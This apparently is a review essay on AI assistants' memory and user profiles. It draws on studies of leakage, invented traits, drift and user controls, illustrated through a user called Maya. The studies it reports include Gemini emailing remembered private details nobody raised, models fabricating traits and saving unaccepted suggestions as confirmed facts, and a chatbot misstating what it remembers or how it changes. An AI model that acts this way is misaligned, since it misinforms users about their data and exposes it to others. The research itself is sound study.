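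A further test examined whether stored information could leave the product through email. Gemini was the only one of the five assistants that would send an email by itself in these tests. The researchers used accounts in which they had induced it to store personal details and had deleted nothing, then checked whether its emails contained details that nobody had mentioned in the current conversation. Gemini disclosed the tested attribute 31.9% of the time. It disclosed 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name and an immigration status. Identifiers such as passport numbers mostly stayed private.

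The researchers wrote prompts to elicit these disclosures, so 31.9% isn't an estimate of how often everyday emails leak. But the result shows that Gemini could pass a remembered detail to someone else even when the user hadn't brought it up. If Maya asked an assistant to email a hotel to change a double room to a single, the email could mention her divorce and reach the hotel before she saw it. A memory page might show her that the assistant had stored the fact, but not who else had received it.

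### Traits that nobody mentioned

Jarin and colleagues searched for facts that they had supplied, so their method couldn't detect traits that an assistant had made up. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, August 2026) looked for made-up traits. The researchers gave 12 language models three facts about an invented person, for example that she works as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat called Pixel. Each model then carried out six tasks for that person, and the researchers repeated this for 150 such people.

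A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about the users into four groups: grounded in the three facts, a reasonable step beyond them, based on a stereotype, or fabricated. Claims in the last two groups counted as unsupported, even if they happened to be true of the invented person. A human who labelled 400 of the claims agreed with Claude 95% of the time about which were unsupported. The share of unsupported claims ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B and averaged 41.6%.

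| Task | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 27.0% |

The tasks explain much of this. A model has to guess when it is asked to describe a home it has never seen, and a convincing letter of recommendation has to mention achievements that three casual facts don't include. When Sun and colleagues instead asked the models to list what they could infer about the user and explain why, only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims were incorrect. Writing a memory page is probably more like making that list than imagining someone's home.

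Sun and colleagues used the models through developer interfaces and didn't test any product's memory, so the 41.6% shouldn't be read as an error rate for memory pages. A better guide is the study by Dash and colleagues, who rated real ChatGPT memories and found that 9% were weakly supported or unsupported. The risk is that a detail invented in a response later gets saved to memory. If an assistant writes in a cover letter that Maya "thrives under pressure", and a background process later reads that chat for facts about her, the phrase could end up on her page.

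A company could have the model check its own claims before saving them, but models differ greatly in how strict they are. Qwen3-8B flagged 13% of its own claims as unsupported, while Claude flagged 48.7% of them. Kimi K2.5 flagged 58.2% of its own claims, while Claude flagged 43.1%. Across the 12 models, those that flagged the fewest claims tended to make the most unsupported ones (correlation −0.60), though with so few models there may be no real relationship. Self-checks were more useful for comparing answers from the same model, because most models' ratings gave a fair indication of which of their answers contained the most unsupported material. A developer could reasonably use such checks to filter one model's memories but not to decide which model is safest.

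Sun and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which models repeatedly updated user profiles. Over eight rounds of conversation with two invented users, GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125. Nine of the 12 models added attributes at a nearly constant rate. GPT-5.4-nano ended with 15 attributes, about as many as it had after the first round, because it replaced most of its entries each time.

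These numbers are only suggestive because they come from two users, and the instructions encouraged growth by telling the models not to remove earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. But the researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because of a contradiction, even though the instructions allowed it. GPT-5.5 inferred an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. If deployed systems behave the same way, a wrong entry may stay in place when a user mentions something that doesn't fit it but doesn't correct it directly.

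An assistant can also save its own suggestions as facts about the user. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the memory stores of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, for proposals that the user had never accepted. When the agents stored such a proposal, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user in 86% to 100% of cases. OpenJarvis also dropped most limits on when a proposal applied, keeping them in only 4% to 11% of cases. For example, if an assistant suggests that Maya book aisle seats on night flights and she changes the subject, it might still save "Prefers aisle seats" to her profile.

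### An audit with access to the logs

An auditor with a product's code and logs can find faults that no set of questions would reveal. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) describes such an audit from September 2026, though it wasn't strictly an outside audit because the researchers had built the product themselves. The product, Lita, is a companion chatbot that starts conversations, says it remembers people and talks about how they have changed it. Nine of the researchers' colleagues used it at work for about a month. The researchers then compared Lita's statements about itself with the users' opinions and with records of what the software had done.

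Lita's long-term memory had three parts: facts about each user, observations about each user's habits, and notes about Lita's own development. In the second and third parts, a new entry that resembled an old one was supposed to strengthen the old one. The program treated two entries as similar if they shared at least three words, which it found by splitting the text at spaces. But the entries were in Japanese, which is normally written without spaces between words, so the program treated each entry as a single word and no two entries could match.

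All 586 entries in those two parts therefore kept their starting confidence score of 0.3. When a store filled up, the program was meant to discard the weakest entry, but because every score was equal, it discarded the oldest. It lost 73.6% of its 402 observations about users' habits, and it tended to lose the largest share for the people who talked to Lita most. It kept 12 of 61 observations about the most talkative participant and 10 of 15 about the least talkative.

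The conversations gave little sign of this. On average, participants rated Lita's memory of earlier talks at 67% of the scale, which was fair, because the store of facts had kept all 253 entries. They rated its understanding of their interests at 50%, although it had lost most of its observations about them. Only one of the nine agreed that Lita felt itself changing through its conversations, and the mechanism behind that statement had never run. The participants were colleagues who mostly had short chats with one chatbot, so their answers can't show how people in general judge such statements. The questionnaire was also anonymous, so the researchers couldn't compare anyone's ratings with that person's logs.

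Participants could display what Lita had stored about them at any time. That list would not have exposed the fault, because it omitted the entries the program had discarded. Ikeda and Ishikawa recommend that operators report how many entries a system writes, merges and discards. These numbers would need explaining, since it isn't obvious what counts as a duplicate. When two members of the team judged whether one note made another redundant, their agreement was 0.02, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

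### A true entry, a complete page and a faithful page

A memory page can contain only true entries and still be incomplete or unfaithful. Each property calls for a different test.

| Property | What it requires | How to test it | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True entry | The entry matches the person, including any conditions | Ask the person | Dash and colleagues' support ratings |
| Complete page | The page includes everything the system holds about the user and can use | Plant facts, then compare the page with the answers | Jarin and colleagues' visibility gap |
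| Faithful page | The page matches what drives the answers | Change one source at a time and compare the answers | Ikeda and Ishikawa's logs, for one chatbot |

A memory such as "User likes Nirvana" may be true even without good support in the chat history. Only the user can confirm whether it is, and Dash and colleagues didn't ask participants whether the assistant's memories about them were accurate.

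Outside testers can show that a profile page is incomplete by getting the assistant to reveal an attribute that the page omits. If they find no such attribute, the page may still be incomplete, because they may not have asked the right question. Confirming Anthropic's claim that users can see everything Claude remembers would therefore require access to Anthropic's own systems.

A complete page isn't necessarily faithful either. It could list every stored fact even if the model didn't use half of them, or if one remark from an old chat affected its answers more than a rule the user had written. To test this, an auditor could change "vegetarian" to "eats meat" on the page, leave everything else alone, and repeat the same request for dinner ideas many times. The auditor would then restore the page, delete the old chats about food and ask again. If the suggestions changed only after the second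 step, the chats were driving them rather than the page. None of these audits ran that experiment on a commercial assistant's memory page. A good result for food wouldn't show that the page was faithful about money or health, so the auditor would have to repeat the test for each subject that mattered.

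## Can people check what an assistant believes about them?

An auditor can set up a test account, plant facts in it and compare hundreds of answers, while Maya has only her own account and perhaps ten spare minutes. But she knows whether she eats fish at home, so a memory page could help her catch errors that an expert would miss. To do that, she has to complete six steps.

| Step | What Maya has to do | How it can go wrong |
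|---|---|---|
| Know | Realize that the assistant keeps information about her | She thinks every chat starts afresh |
| Find | Open the right page | She asks the chatbot instead and gets a partial answer |
| Understand | Work out what an entry means and where it came from | Nothing beside "pescatarian" tells her that one trip produced it |
| Notice | Spot wrong entries and missing ones | She approves "is vegetarian" and forgets the exception for travel |
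| Change | Correct or delete the entry | She deletes the entry but not the chat behind it |
| Confirm | Check that later answers change | She asks for one recipe, gets lentils and stops looking |

If 80% of the people who reach each of the six steps complete it, only about 26% complete all six ($0.8^6 \approx 0.26$). A memory page can therefore do well in a study where researchers open it for participants, yet help few people at home.

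### What people think memory is

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation), Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, about how they thought ChatGPT's memory worked. The participants' answers fell into four groups.

Starting a new chat removes the old conversation from the context window, but if memory is on, details about the user can still reach the new chat. Some people thought that memory lasted only as long as one conversation, and anyone who believes this has no reason to look for a memory page.

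Others thought that their chats became part of ChatGPT's training data, and one worried about this happening "from the very beginning". This explanation confuses training with memory. OpenAI may train models on the chats and remembered information in personal accounts if a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. But it stores what ChatGPT remembers about Maya with her account, so turning off that setting wouldn't remove her diet from ChatGPT's memory.

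A third group described memory as an active process. One person in software engineering imagined the model picking out points worth keeping and putting them in a separate "memory", which is close to how saved memories work. The fourth group, which included an AI researcher who had never used the feature, said they didn't know how memory worked.

Zhang and colleagues don't count how many people held each view, and a small group of young people can't show how common these mistakes are. Surveys have found similar problems, though. For *Cybersecurity Assessment of ChatGPT's Memory Feature*, Ghimire, Dhungana and colleagues surveyed 150 people while the feature was still new. Many didn't know about it, and most of those who did didn't know in detail how to manage it. The researchers also examined 297 stored items from 55 accounts, mostly those of college students, and judged 11% of the items to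 have low accuracy. Presumably, some of these users had mistakes stored on a page they didn't know existed.

Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from varied backgrounds. The users saw ChatGPT's memory as unforgetting, detailed, accurate and unemotional compared with human memory. Most were unpleasantly surprised when they learned what it remembered about them, and they wanted memory to be easier to see, reach and control. Their belief in its accuracy may matter most here, because people have little reason to check a record they assume is right.

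### Eighteen people and 215 inferences

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how people judge inferences about themselves. Its participants were 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, aged 18 to 54, half of them women. Fifteen used language models every day, and the group rated its familiarity with AI at 4.3 out of 5 on average.

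Each participant supplied an export of their ChatGPT history. The researchers' tool, the Reflective Layer, processed up to 100 recent conversations and took up to four of the user's messages from each. A small model extracted facts the user had stated. A stronger model then drew conclusions from those facts and scored each conclusion for confidence and sensitivity. For instance, it could infer a likely salary of $180,000 to $250,000 from "works as a software engineer at Google."

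Participants could browse the inferences by category, sort them by sensitivity and trace each one back to the messages that produced it. They then rated about twelve each. They chose half of these themselves, one from each of six categories such as identity, relationships and goals. For the other half, the tool chose the most sensitive remaining inference in each category.

Participants rated 77% of the 215 inferences as accurate, 7% as neither accurate nor inaccurate, and 16% as inaccurate. Because of how the researchers selected these inferences, the figures don't apply to everything the tool inferred.

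The average comfort rating was 4 out of 5, and participants reported far more interest than distress. One compared the experience to reading a journal. Yet 14 of the 18 participants found at least one inference uncomfortable. Of the uncomfortable inferences, 22 were wrong and 15 were correct but about something the person didn't want brought up, such as a legal record connected with gender identity.

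People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (an average comfort rating of 1.74) than with intrusive ones they expected (3.17). When an intrusive inference surprised them, they objected less to the conclusion itself than to the tool's ability to reach it. When one woman read that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows."

Advertising profiles had been producing this reaction for more than a decade. In the studies that Monteiro and colleagues review, researchers showed people the interests that Google, Facebook and other companies had inferred from their activity. People were often surprised by what they saw. They found some profiles useful and others creepy, and some people used the pages to change entries. *"That's Not Me"*, a 2020 paper by Hautea, Munasinghe and Rader, examines such inferences. But one study found that looking at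 Google's My Activity page made people less concerned, which benefits Google whether or not the page gave them any more control.

Many of the tool's mistakes in the ChatGPT study came from treating a task as a description of the user. One participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool took a detail from it as a fact about them. Another had brainstormed for a course called "acting for business", which the tool recorded as an interest in acting. Some inferences were based on messages from someone else who used the same account. Participants used the links to the original messages to tell whether the tool had misread the context or made something up.

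Participants saw little use in 23 of the 166 inferences they rated accurate. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for the person. The last figure is less reliable because about half the participants found such tools too abstract to distinguish from advertisers. People were also more wary of sharing inferences about their relationships than about their interests.

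Participants wanted different controls for different problems. They wanted to correct wrong inferences, ideally just by replying to them. Some were happy for the company to keep an inference that was right but private, as long as nobody else could use it. Participants also wanted details that mattered for only one task to expire, and they wanted the assistant to ask before passing anything to a third party. With these controls, Maya could correct "pescatarian", set an expiry date for her week in Lisbon, and strictly limit any mention of her divorce, none of which she could do with an on-off switch for memory.

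The study provides less evidence about whether people can check ChatGPT's own inferences, which may differ from those the researchers' tool produced. Participants also rated only the inferences the tool showed them, so the 77% figure doesn't account for any it missed.

### Would they notice a mistake?

The reliability of an accuracy rating depends on how well the rater can recognize errors. In the 1940s, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave each of his students the same personality profile, with text taken from a horoscope book, and they rated it as a good description of themselves. Nearly any user would probably also rate an entry such as "values clear communication" as accurate.

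People may also change their minds to fit the profile. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), participants compared their ratings of their own behaviour at work with ratings that an AI had inferred from workplace records. In 99 of 411 comparisons, they looked for a middle ground. One decided that they had underestimated how talkative they were and that "the AI was right". The AI may well have been right, since people judge themselves poorly in some respects. But a user's agreement can't confirm an inference if seeing the inference helped to change the user's mind.

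A direct test would plant errors in a person's profile and count how many the person finds. No one appears to have published such an experiment on an AI assistant. The closest evidence comes from research on choice blindness, in which experimenters secretly alter people's answers and then ask them to explain or review the altered answers as their own.

In *Self-delivered misinformation*, experimenters moved three of each participant's answers by an average of more than half the rating scale. The 54 participants corrected 61% of the changes, but 72% of participants missed at least one. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) reversed people's answers to questions about moral principles and current controversies. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of two. Many then argued fluently for the opposite of their original view.

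These results are worrying because participants had given their original answers only minutes before, while a memory page may describe a remark from last year. Still, there are reasons to expect people to do better with an assistant. In *Depolarizing American voters*, people corrected only 12% of the altered answers in one experiment but 41% in another. The paper tentatively attributes the difference to how the answers were changed. The first experiment used a magic trick with a paper survey, and because people don't expect ink to change, they may have taken the altered answers as their own. In the second, they could blame a computer fault. Users who already expect chatbots to make mistakes might also be quicker to reject a false entry. Maya's diet is also a plainer fact than her view of a moral principle, so an error about it may be easier to notice.

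*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which 50 people chose the better of two AI answers and the researchers sometimes swapped their choice afterwards. Some participants who didn't report the swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. They apparently remembered something of it, but not enough to object. On a memory page with only the question "Is this right?", they would be recorded as agreeing.

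Missing information is harder to notice than wrong information because there is nothing on the page to object to. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) explains that people can't see an AI's choice if the interface silently hides information because of it, and that they may not recognize a visible choice as a choice. In one study of design feedback, people who compared two prototypes commented on the differences and overlooked the features both shared. An assistant could use this tendency by asking Maya which of two entries fits better, "vegetarian" or "vegetarian at home, eats fish when travelling", so that the contrast draws her attention to the exception. This only works for omissions the system can guess, and careful reading won't show her what the interface hides.

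A proper test wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could take a copy of someone's real profile, make three entries false, delete two important ones and ask the person to fix it. They would also need to count how many true entries the person rejected, because someone who rejected every entry would catch all the false ones.

### 1,775 film fans and 216 editors

In *Co-Authoring the Self*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave people readable profiles on MovieLens, a working film recommendation site run for research, to see what they would do with them. For eight weeks from late March 2025, 1,775 active users had a button on their home page that opened three short texts about the films they had recently enjoyed, those they had always liked and those they disliked. A language model had written the texts from each user's ratings. A pop-up announced the feature the first time each user logged in.

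Of these users, 216 (12%) edited their profile at least once, and 96 of them did so more than once. Sun and colleagues describe the other 1,559 as people who read their profiles without editing them, but they don't report how many opened the page. Some may have read the profile and found nothing to fix, and others may have closed the pop-up and forgotten about it.

Users who edited their profiles disagreed with much of what they read. They deleted or largely replaced over half of the text about films they disliked, but kept nearly two-thirds of the sentences about long-standing favourites. One user replaced a sentence about disliking strong female characters with "Reality TV is garbage". Another profile included the claim that the user didn't care for films starring Michael J. Fox, Michael Keaton or Michael Moore, who have little in common besides their first name, and the user removed two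 of the three.

The summaries mostly matched the data behind them. Three researchers compared 100 sets of summaries with the groups of film tags that the model had worked from and found 98% consistent. But one user's ratings didn't reflect their own taste, because they had watched films with other people and rated them afterwards. Only the user could know that the resulting summary was wrong, since an auditor would have found that it matched the data.

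Editing was most common in the second week and then declined. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the profiles and the users' views were converging, but the novelty may just have worn off.

People who edited their profile once viewed more than three times as many films as non-editors and rated 63% more, after the researchers adjusted for each person's earlier activity. But editing may not have caused these differences, because the study had no control group and keen users are more likely both to edit a profile and to watch films. The differences between the groups also explained only about 2% of the variation in films viewed and less than 1% in every other measure.

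The edits could not have improved anyone's recommendations, because the researchers had kept the profiles separate from the system that recommended films. The language model used each edit when it next rewrote the summary, but a user who deleted Michael Keaton from their profile would have got the same recommendations as before. Only 26 of the 216 editors completed the final survey. They reported moderate satisfaction, little help in understanding their own preferences and no clear gain in understanding the recommendations.

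### Trying to make an assistant forget

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, tested the later steps, from finding the controls to confirming that they worked. They first collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten. The incidents fell into 15 categories. Some were familiar, such as health and finances. Most lists of sensitive data leave out others, such as negative feelings about oneself, conflicts with colleagues or friends, and looking for a new job while still employed. Romantic relationships have their own category, which would cover Maya's divorce.

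The researchers then built an assistant with two versions of memory. The ordinary version could save information from any chat, and users could inspect and delete memories afterwards. The other version added FENCE, a filter for categories of conversation that users choose once, during setup. FENCE labels matching conversations, excludes them from memory and deletes them after 24 hours unless the user decides to keep them.

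Fifteen people tried both versions, in different orders. Each got an invented situation based on something they had once wanted an AI to forget, so they didn't have to disclose the real information again. They sent the assistant a prepared message about the invented situation, then did whatever they thought would stop the assistant from remembering it.

With the ordinary version, only three of the 15 participants found the memory page by themselves. Seven told the chatbot to forget the information, two deleted the conversation, and the rest tried something else or took no clear action. All 15 used AI at least weekly and had wanted something forgotten before. The page was in a prototype, so the figure doesn't apply to ChatGPT or Claude, but it suggests that many people will try the chat box first. A company could have the chatbot respond to these requests by opening the relevant entry and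 asking for confirmation.

| Median rating | Ordinary memory | With FENCE |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | 5.75 | 6.25 |
| Trust | 3 | 4 |
| Understanding of what the system remembers | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 4 | 3 |

Only the first three of the four differences were statistically significant. With FENCE, people didn't have to watch for every sensitive remark, but they did have to choose categories and consider exceptions. FENCE's setup screens also explained how memory worked, which may account for part of the improvement in understanding.

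Some participants agreed that a conversation was sensitive but didn't want to lose all of it. A long chat might contain months of useful material and one private paragraph. If Maya mentioned her divorce while changing a hotel booking, FENCE would keep the whole conversation out of memory, including her rule about refunds.

Some people tested whether the assistant had forgotten what they told it to forget. One participant asked it to forget a phone number, received a confirmation and immediately asked for the number again. The assistant claimed not to remember it, but the participant said, "I don't believe it." The number was still visible further up the chat.

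Asking in the same chat was a poor test because the model could still read the earlier message. Another participant proposed the better test of opening a new chat and asking about both the forgotten conversation and an ordinary one, which acts as a control. If the assistant remembers neither, it may just be failing to search its memory, so the result doesn't show that the first conversation was forgotten.

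Maya could improve on this by waiting a few days, since updates can take time, and by giving the assistant a task instead of asking it a question. Answers to direct questions can be misleading, as Jarin and colleagues found with Copilot. To find out whether the assistant has dropped "pescatarian", she could ask it to plan a week of dinners. Even a good result would show only that the assistant didn't use the entry this time.

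None of these studies followed a user through all six steps:

| Study | Steps tested | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Knowing, understanding | Interviews only, with no task on a memory page |
| Chen and colleagues | Knowing, reacting to the contents | Any measure of whether corrections worked |
| Monteiro and colleagues | Understanding, noticing errors | Inferences from ChatGPT's own memory |
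| Choice-blindness experiments | Noticing errors | An assistant |
| Sun and colleagues | Noticing errors, changing the text | Counts of who opened the page, and any link to recommendations |
| Xu and colleagues | Finding, changing, confirming | Everyday use of a real account |

### Who will keep the profile up to date?

A sceptic could argue that all this hardly matters because few people will maintain a profile, however good the page is. The MovieLens trial supports that view, since 88% of its users changed nothing in eight weeks, even though they were film enthusiasts and the button was on their home page. Most people care less about an assistant's notes on them than film fans care about their taste in films.

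A profile is sometimes short enough to check in full. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella analysed 12,112 saved memories from 766 people who had donated their data. That is an average of about 16 each, which takes a minute or two to read. But some people have far more, and if a system keeps adding inferences, as most models did in the small pilot described earlier, the profile will soon be longer than anyone is willing to read.

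A low rate of editing isn't necessarily a failure. People whose profiles are correct have nothing to edit, and the option to edit is worth having even if most people never use it. But this reasoning assumes that people with serious errors in their profiles do edit them. Nobody has shown that, and the choice-blindness experiments give some reason to doubt it.

A better response is to ask less of the user. An assistant can ask about an entry when it saves it. Many of Monteiro and colleagues' participants would probably have liked this, since they often objected to having a trait inferred from a task. But if the assistant asked about every inference, people would soon approve them without reading, as they do with cookie notices. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge this tension but don't resolve it. A sensible compromise is to ask only when a mistake would have serious consequences. For example,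 the assistant could check that Maya still wants only refundable bookings before it pays for a hotel, but it needn't interrupt her about a lentil recipe.

Sources shown beside an answer are even better timed, because the user already has a reason to care. If Maya gets three fish restaurants for a Tuesday night at home and sees "enjoyed grilled sea bass in Lisbon" underneath, she doesn't need to know that a memory page exists. She skips the first two steps and much of the third. ChatGPT's Sources panel works roughly this way, though it may be incomplete. It also can't help when a wrong entry keeps a good restaurant from appearing, because Maya sees no odd answer to question.

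With standing rules like those in FENCE, users have to decide what to protect at the start. Four participants protected all 15 categories, which takes little thought but gives up a lot of personalization. The company's defaults apply to everyone who never opens the settings, so they probably matter more than any control on the page.

Expert auditors can do the steps that need time and technical skill. Garimella, for example, found that 14.6% of the memories contained names and that 29 gave a location as precise as a postcode or address. No single user could discover such a pattern. Auditors can also run the repeated tests that show whether a correction works. But they can't tell whether Maya eats fish at home, or that a MovieLens user was rating someone else's choice of film, so each person still has to judge the facts about their own life.

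Together, these replies answer most of the objection. It remains strong against any design that depends on people reviewing their profiles regularly, but is much weaker against letting them fix an entry that has just caused a bad answer, since that takes only a few seconds and little diligence.

### Feeling in control

Most of these studies asked people how they felt about their control over a system, which is easier to measure than the control itself. People's sense of control can differ from the control they actually have. Columbia Journalism Review counted the phrase "You're in control" five times in OpenAI's documentation about memory, and contrasted it with Dash and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT had saved 96% of memories without an explicit request.

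FENCE shows how the gap can arise even with a careful design. Participants trusted it more than ordinary memory, and one felt "much safer". In a separate test on 1,300 messages, the small model FENCE used to detect sensitive categories found 82% of the labels human reviewers had assigned, and about a third of the labels it applied were wrong. Larger models found up to 94%, with a similar share of false alarms. Participants had tried only a few conversations each, so their trust couldn't reflect these rates. The conversations FENCE missed would have gone into memory as usual, with no warning to the user.

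A company can also make people feel better by showing them less. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes Mikhail Parakhin as recalling that the first plan for memory in Microsoft's Bing was to let users see and edit their profiles. People objected to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", and the company "had to hide it". Hiding the profile would have ended the complaints and could have looked like an improvement in a satisfaction survey, but it also removed users' only chance to dispute the entries.

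TalkTuner's users were in a better position, because they could change a setting, have the chatbot answer again and see the difference at once. This comparison gives users some evidence that their feeling of control is justified, though one changed answer doesn't show that the correction will last.

Researchers could test whether people's sense of control matches their actual control by giving half of the participants a working editor and the other half one that saves their changes but ignores them. If both groups felt equally in control after a month, companies could no longer cite that feeling as evidence that their controls work. The MovieLens editor fell between the two, since edits carried over into later summaries but never affected the recommendations. Some users still kept correcting their profiles for weeks.

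## What happens when the user changes, or the assistant changes the user?

An accurate profile can become inaccurate even if nobody edits it. Suppose that in March, Maya's assistant has a correct entry about her diet: "Vegetarian at home, eats fish when travelling." By October, that entry could be causing problems for any of four reasons.

Her situation may have changed. Suppose she moves to Porto for a job. She still eats fish only when she travels, but an assistant that associates Porto with travel will keep suggesting fish.

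Her values may have changed. She reads about overfishing and gives up fish altogether, so the entry is wrong wherever she lives.

The system may have rewritten its record. For example, a background process could have shortened Maya's entry to "mostly vegetarian", dropping the exception even though Maya hasn't changed.

Or the assistant may have changed what she wants. It suggests fish restaurants on every trip, then seafood recipes when she gets home. She tries a few, gets used to them, and by October she likes fish on weeknights.

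Drift is a growing mismatch between the user model and the user, caused by a new situation, new values or a careless rewrite. The assistant's influence on the user can instead reduce the mismatch. If the assistant wrongly recorded that Maya loves seafood, and its suggestions then gave her a taste for it, her preferences would have moved closer to the record. Asking her whether the entry was true would not reveal a problem.

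### Do models notice that someone has changed?

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants described a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again about two weeks later. Of the 470 experiences that went ahead, 17.5% came with a large change, meaning two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Participants chose preferences they thought might change, and some of the movement may reflect inconsistent use of the scale. Even so, someone who uses an assistant for years will probably go through many such changes.

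The researchers then simulated 360 users, each with six months of conversations. These users mention life events but don't say how the events changed their preferences. One user likes Socratic discussion but prefers direct advice after becoming a chief executive. Models had to choose the best of five responses, one of which often matched the old preference.

The most accurate of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. When models were wrong, they picked the outdated response 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if their errors had been evenly spread. All 25 showed this bias, but it was small. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so most errors must have had another cause.

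In a more useful follow-up on 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon saw only the relevant conversations and scored 27% and 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. This is a good argument for an editable record, since Maya would type a sentence like that into it. Having her state the change is also safer than having the assistant guess, because many people who become chief executives still enjoy a Socratic discussion.

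*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested changes with more obvious consequences. In one example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The researchers first asked each system directly whether the old fact still held. They then asked for help in a way that assumed it did, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user "rides every day". Finally, they made a practical request, such as a commuting plan for the week. The table averages the results over 400 scenarios.

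| System | Direct question | False assumption | Practical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% |

Gemini usually detected that the user had stopped cycling, but it still tended to go along with a request that implied the user still cycled. CUPMEM, the researchers' memory system, compares each new conversation with older entries and marks them as active or stale, or marks the current state as unknown. With CUPMEM, GPT-4o-mini's overall score rose from 8.7% to 68%, but it remained well behind Gemini on practical requests, so marking an entry as stale doesn't guarantee good advice.

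Some scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, and the system is expected to conclude that the user has moved away. But the user might be on holiday. An assistant that silently changed the user's home address would make the same kind of mistake as one that called Maya a pescatarian after a trip to Lisbon.

### How each form goes wrong

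| Form | Typical failure | What Maya would see |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | The words stay the same while her life changes | Text that was once correct and still looks it |
| Automatic summary | A rewrite drops a condition or an exception | The new text, but not what it replaced |
| Learned vector | It shifts after each choice, including accidental ones | Different answers, with no explanation |

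Small risks add up when a system rewrites a summary often. If each nightly rewrite had a 99% chance of preserving Maya's exception for travel, the exception would have about a 40% chance of lasting 90 nights ($0.99^{90} \approx 0.40$).

Rewriting can also add an exception. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes a simulated user who ate meat but later ruled out pork. A memory system that maintained its own summary recorded the change, while one that searched old records returned past orders for pork-trotter hotpot. This example involves only one simulated user, and OpenJarvis showed that an agent can also drop such limits.

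A learned vector doesn't become outdated quite as a sentence does, because new choices keep changing it. But it may lag behind, as Maya's learned preference for short answers did, and she isn't notified when it changes. An operator could keep dated copies of the vector and run the same requests through the old and new versions. The assistant could then tell her, "Your answers have become shorter since March", which she could confirm or reject.

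### Keeping a record current

An expiry date suits a temporary fact, such as Maya's week in Lisbon, because the system doesn't have to guess where she went next. If the end date is uncertain, as with "Maya is new to her job", the entry can have a review date instead. ChatGPT's summary now updates such entries automatically, but it still failed about a quarter of OpenAI's tests of accuracy over time.

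Recording an entry's scope helps when the entry depends on another fact. The system should store "eats fish when away from home" and record the user's home separately, instead of storing "eats fish in Porto". When the user moves, the system can update the home field and the diet entry will still apply.

To give recent evidence more weight, a system can use a half-life, the time it takes for an observation to lose half its influence. After $t$ days, an observation with a half-life of $h$ days has the weight

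$$w = 2^{-t/h}.$$

Suppose Maya chose 20 vegetarian dinners about 90 days ago and three fish dinners a week ago. With a half-life of 30 days, the vegetarian dinners count for 2.5 and the fish dinners for 2.55, so the system ranks fish first. With a half-life of 90 days, they count for 10 and 2.8, so vegetarian stays first. The shorter half-life responds faster to a real change in her preferences, but it could also treat a temporary change, such as a week of eating fish in Lisbon, as a lasting one. Stated rules shouldn't fade this way, because with a half-life of 30 days, a booking rule that Maya stated a year ago would have only 0.02% of its original weight.

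A version history should contain the old wording, the date of the change and the reason for it. *HabitusMem* (2026) gives a case in which an agent had to avoid options based on a preference that the user had withdrawn. The agent's memory still held that preference, marked as retracted, so the agent could recognize it under three different wordings. Without that entry, the agent would have had nothing to compare the options with. Keeping retracted entries suits a diet, but not a subject like the divorce, which Maya wants erased.

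The newest entry shouldn't always win. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes a test in which an assistant must follow an updated preference instead of an outdated one. That's right if Maya has given up fish, but not if the newest entry is just her sea bass dinner. Before making a major change, the assistant can ask. A simple rule is to ask when

$$p \times c > a,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the assistant is wrong, $c$ is the cost of the mistake and $a$ is the annoyance of a question. If a non-refundable booking would bother Maya 200 times as much as a question, the assistant should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 0.5%. If an unwanted recipe would bother her only five times as much, the threshold is 20%.

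Some ChatGPT users have asked for a way to pin entries. If Maya pinned her booking rule, the system could ask whether it still applies, but only she could change its wording.

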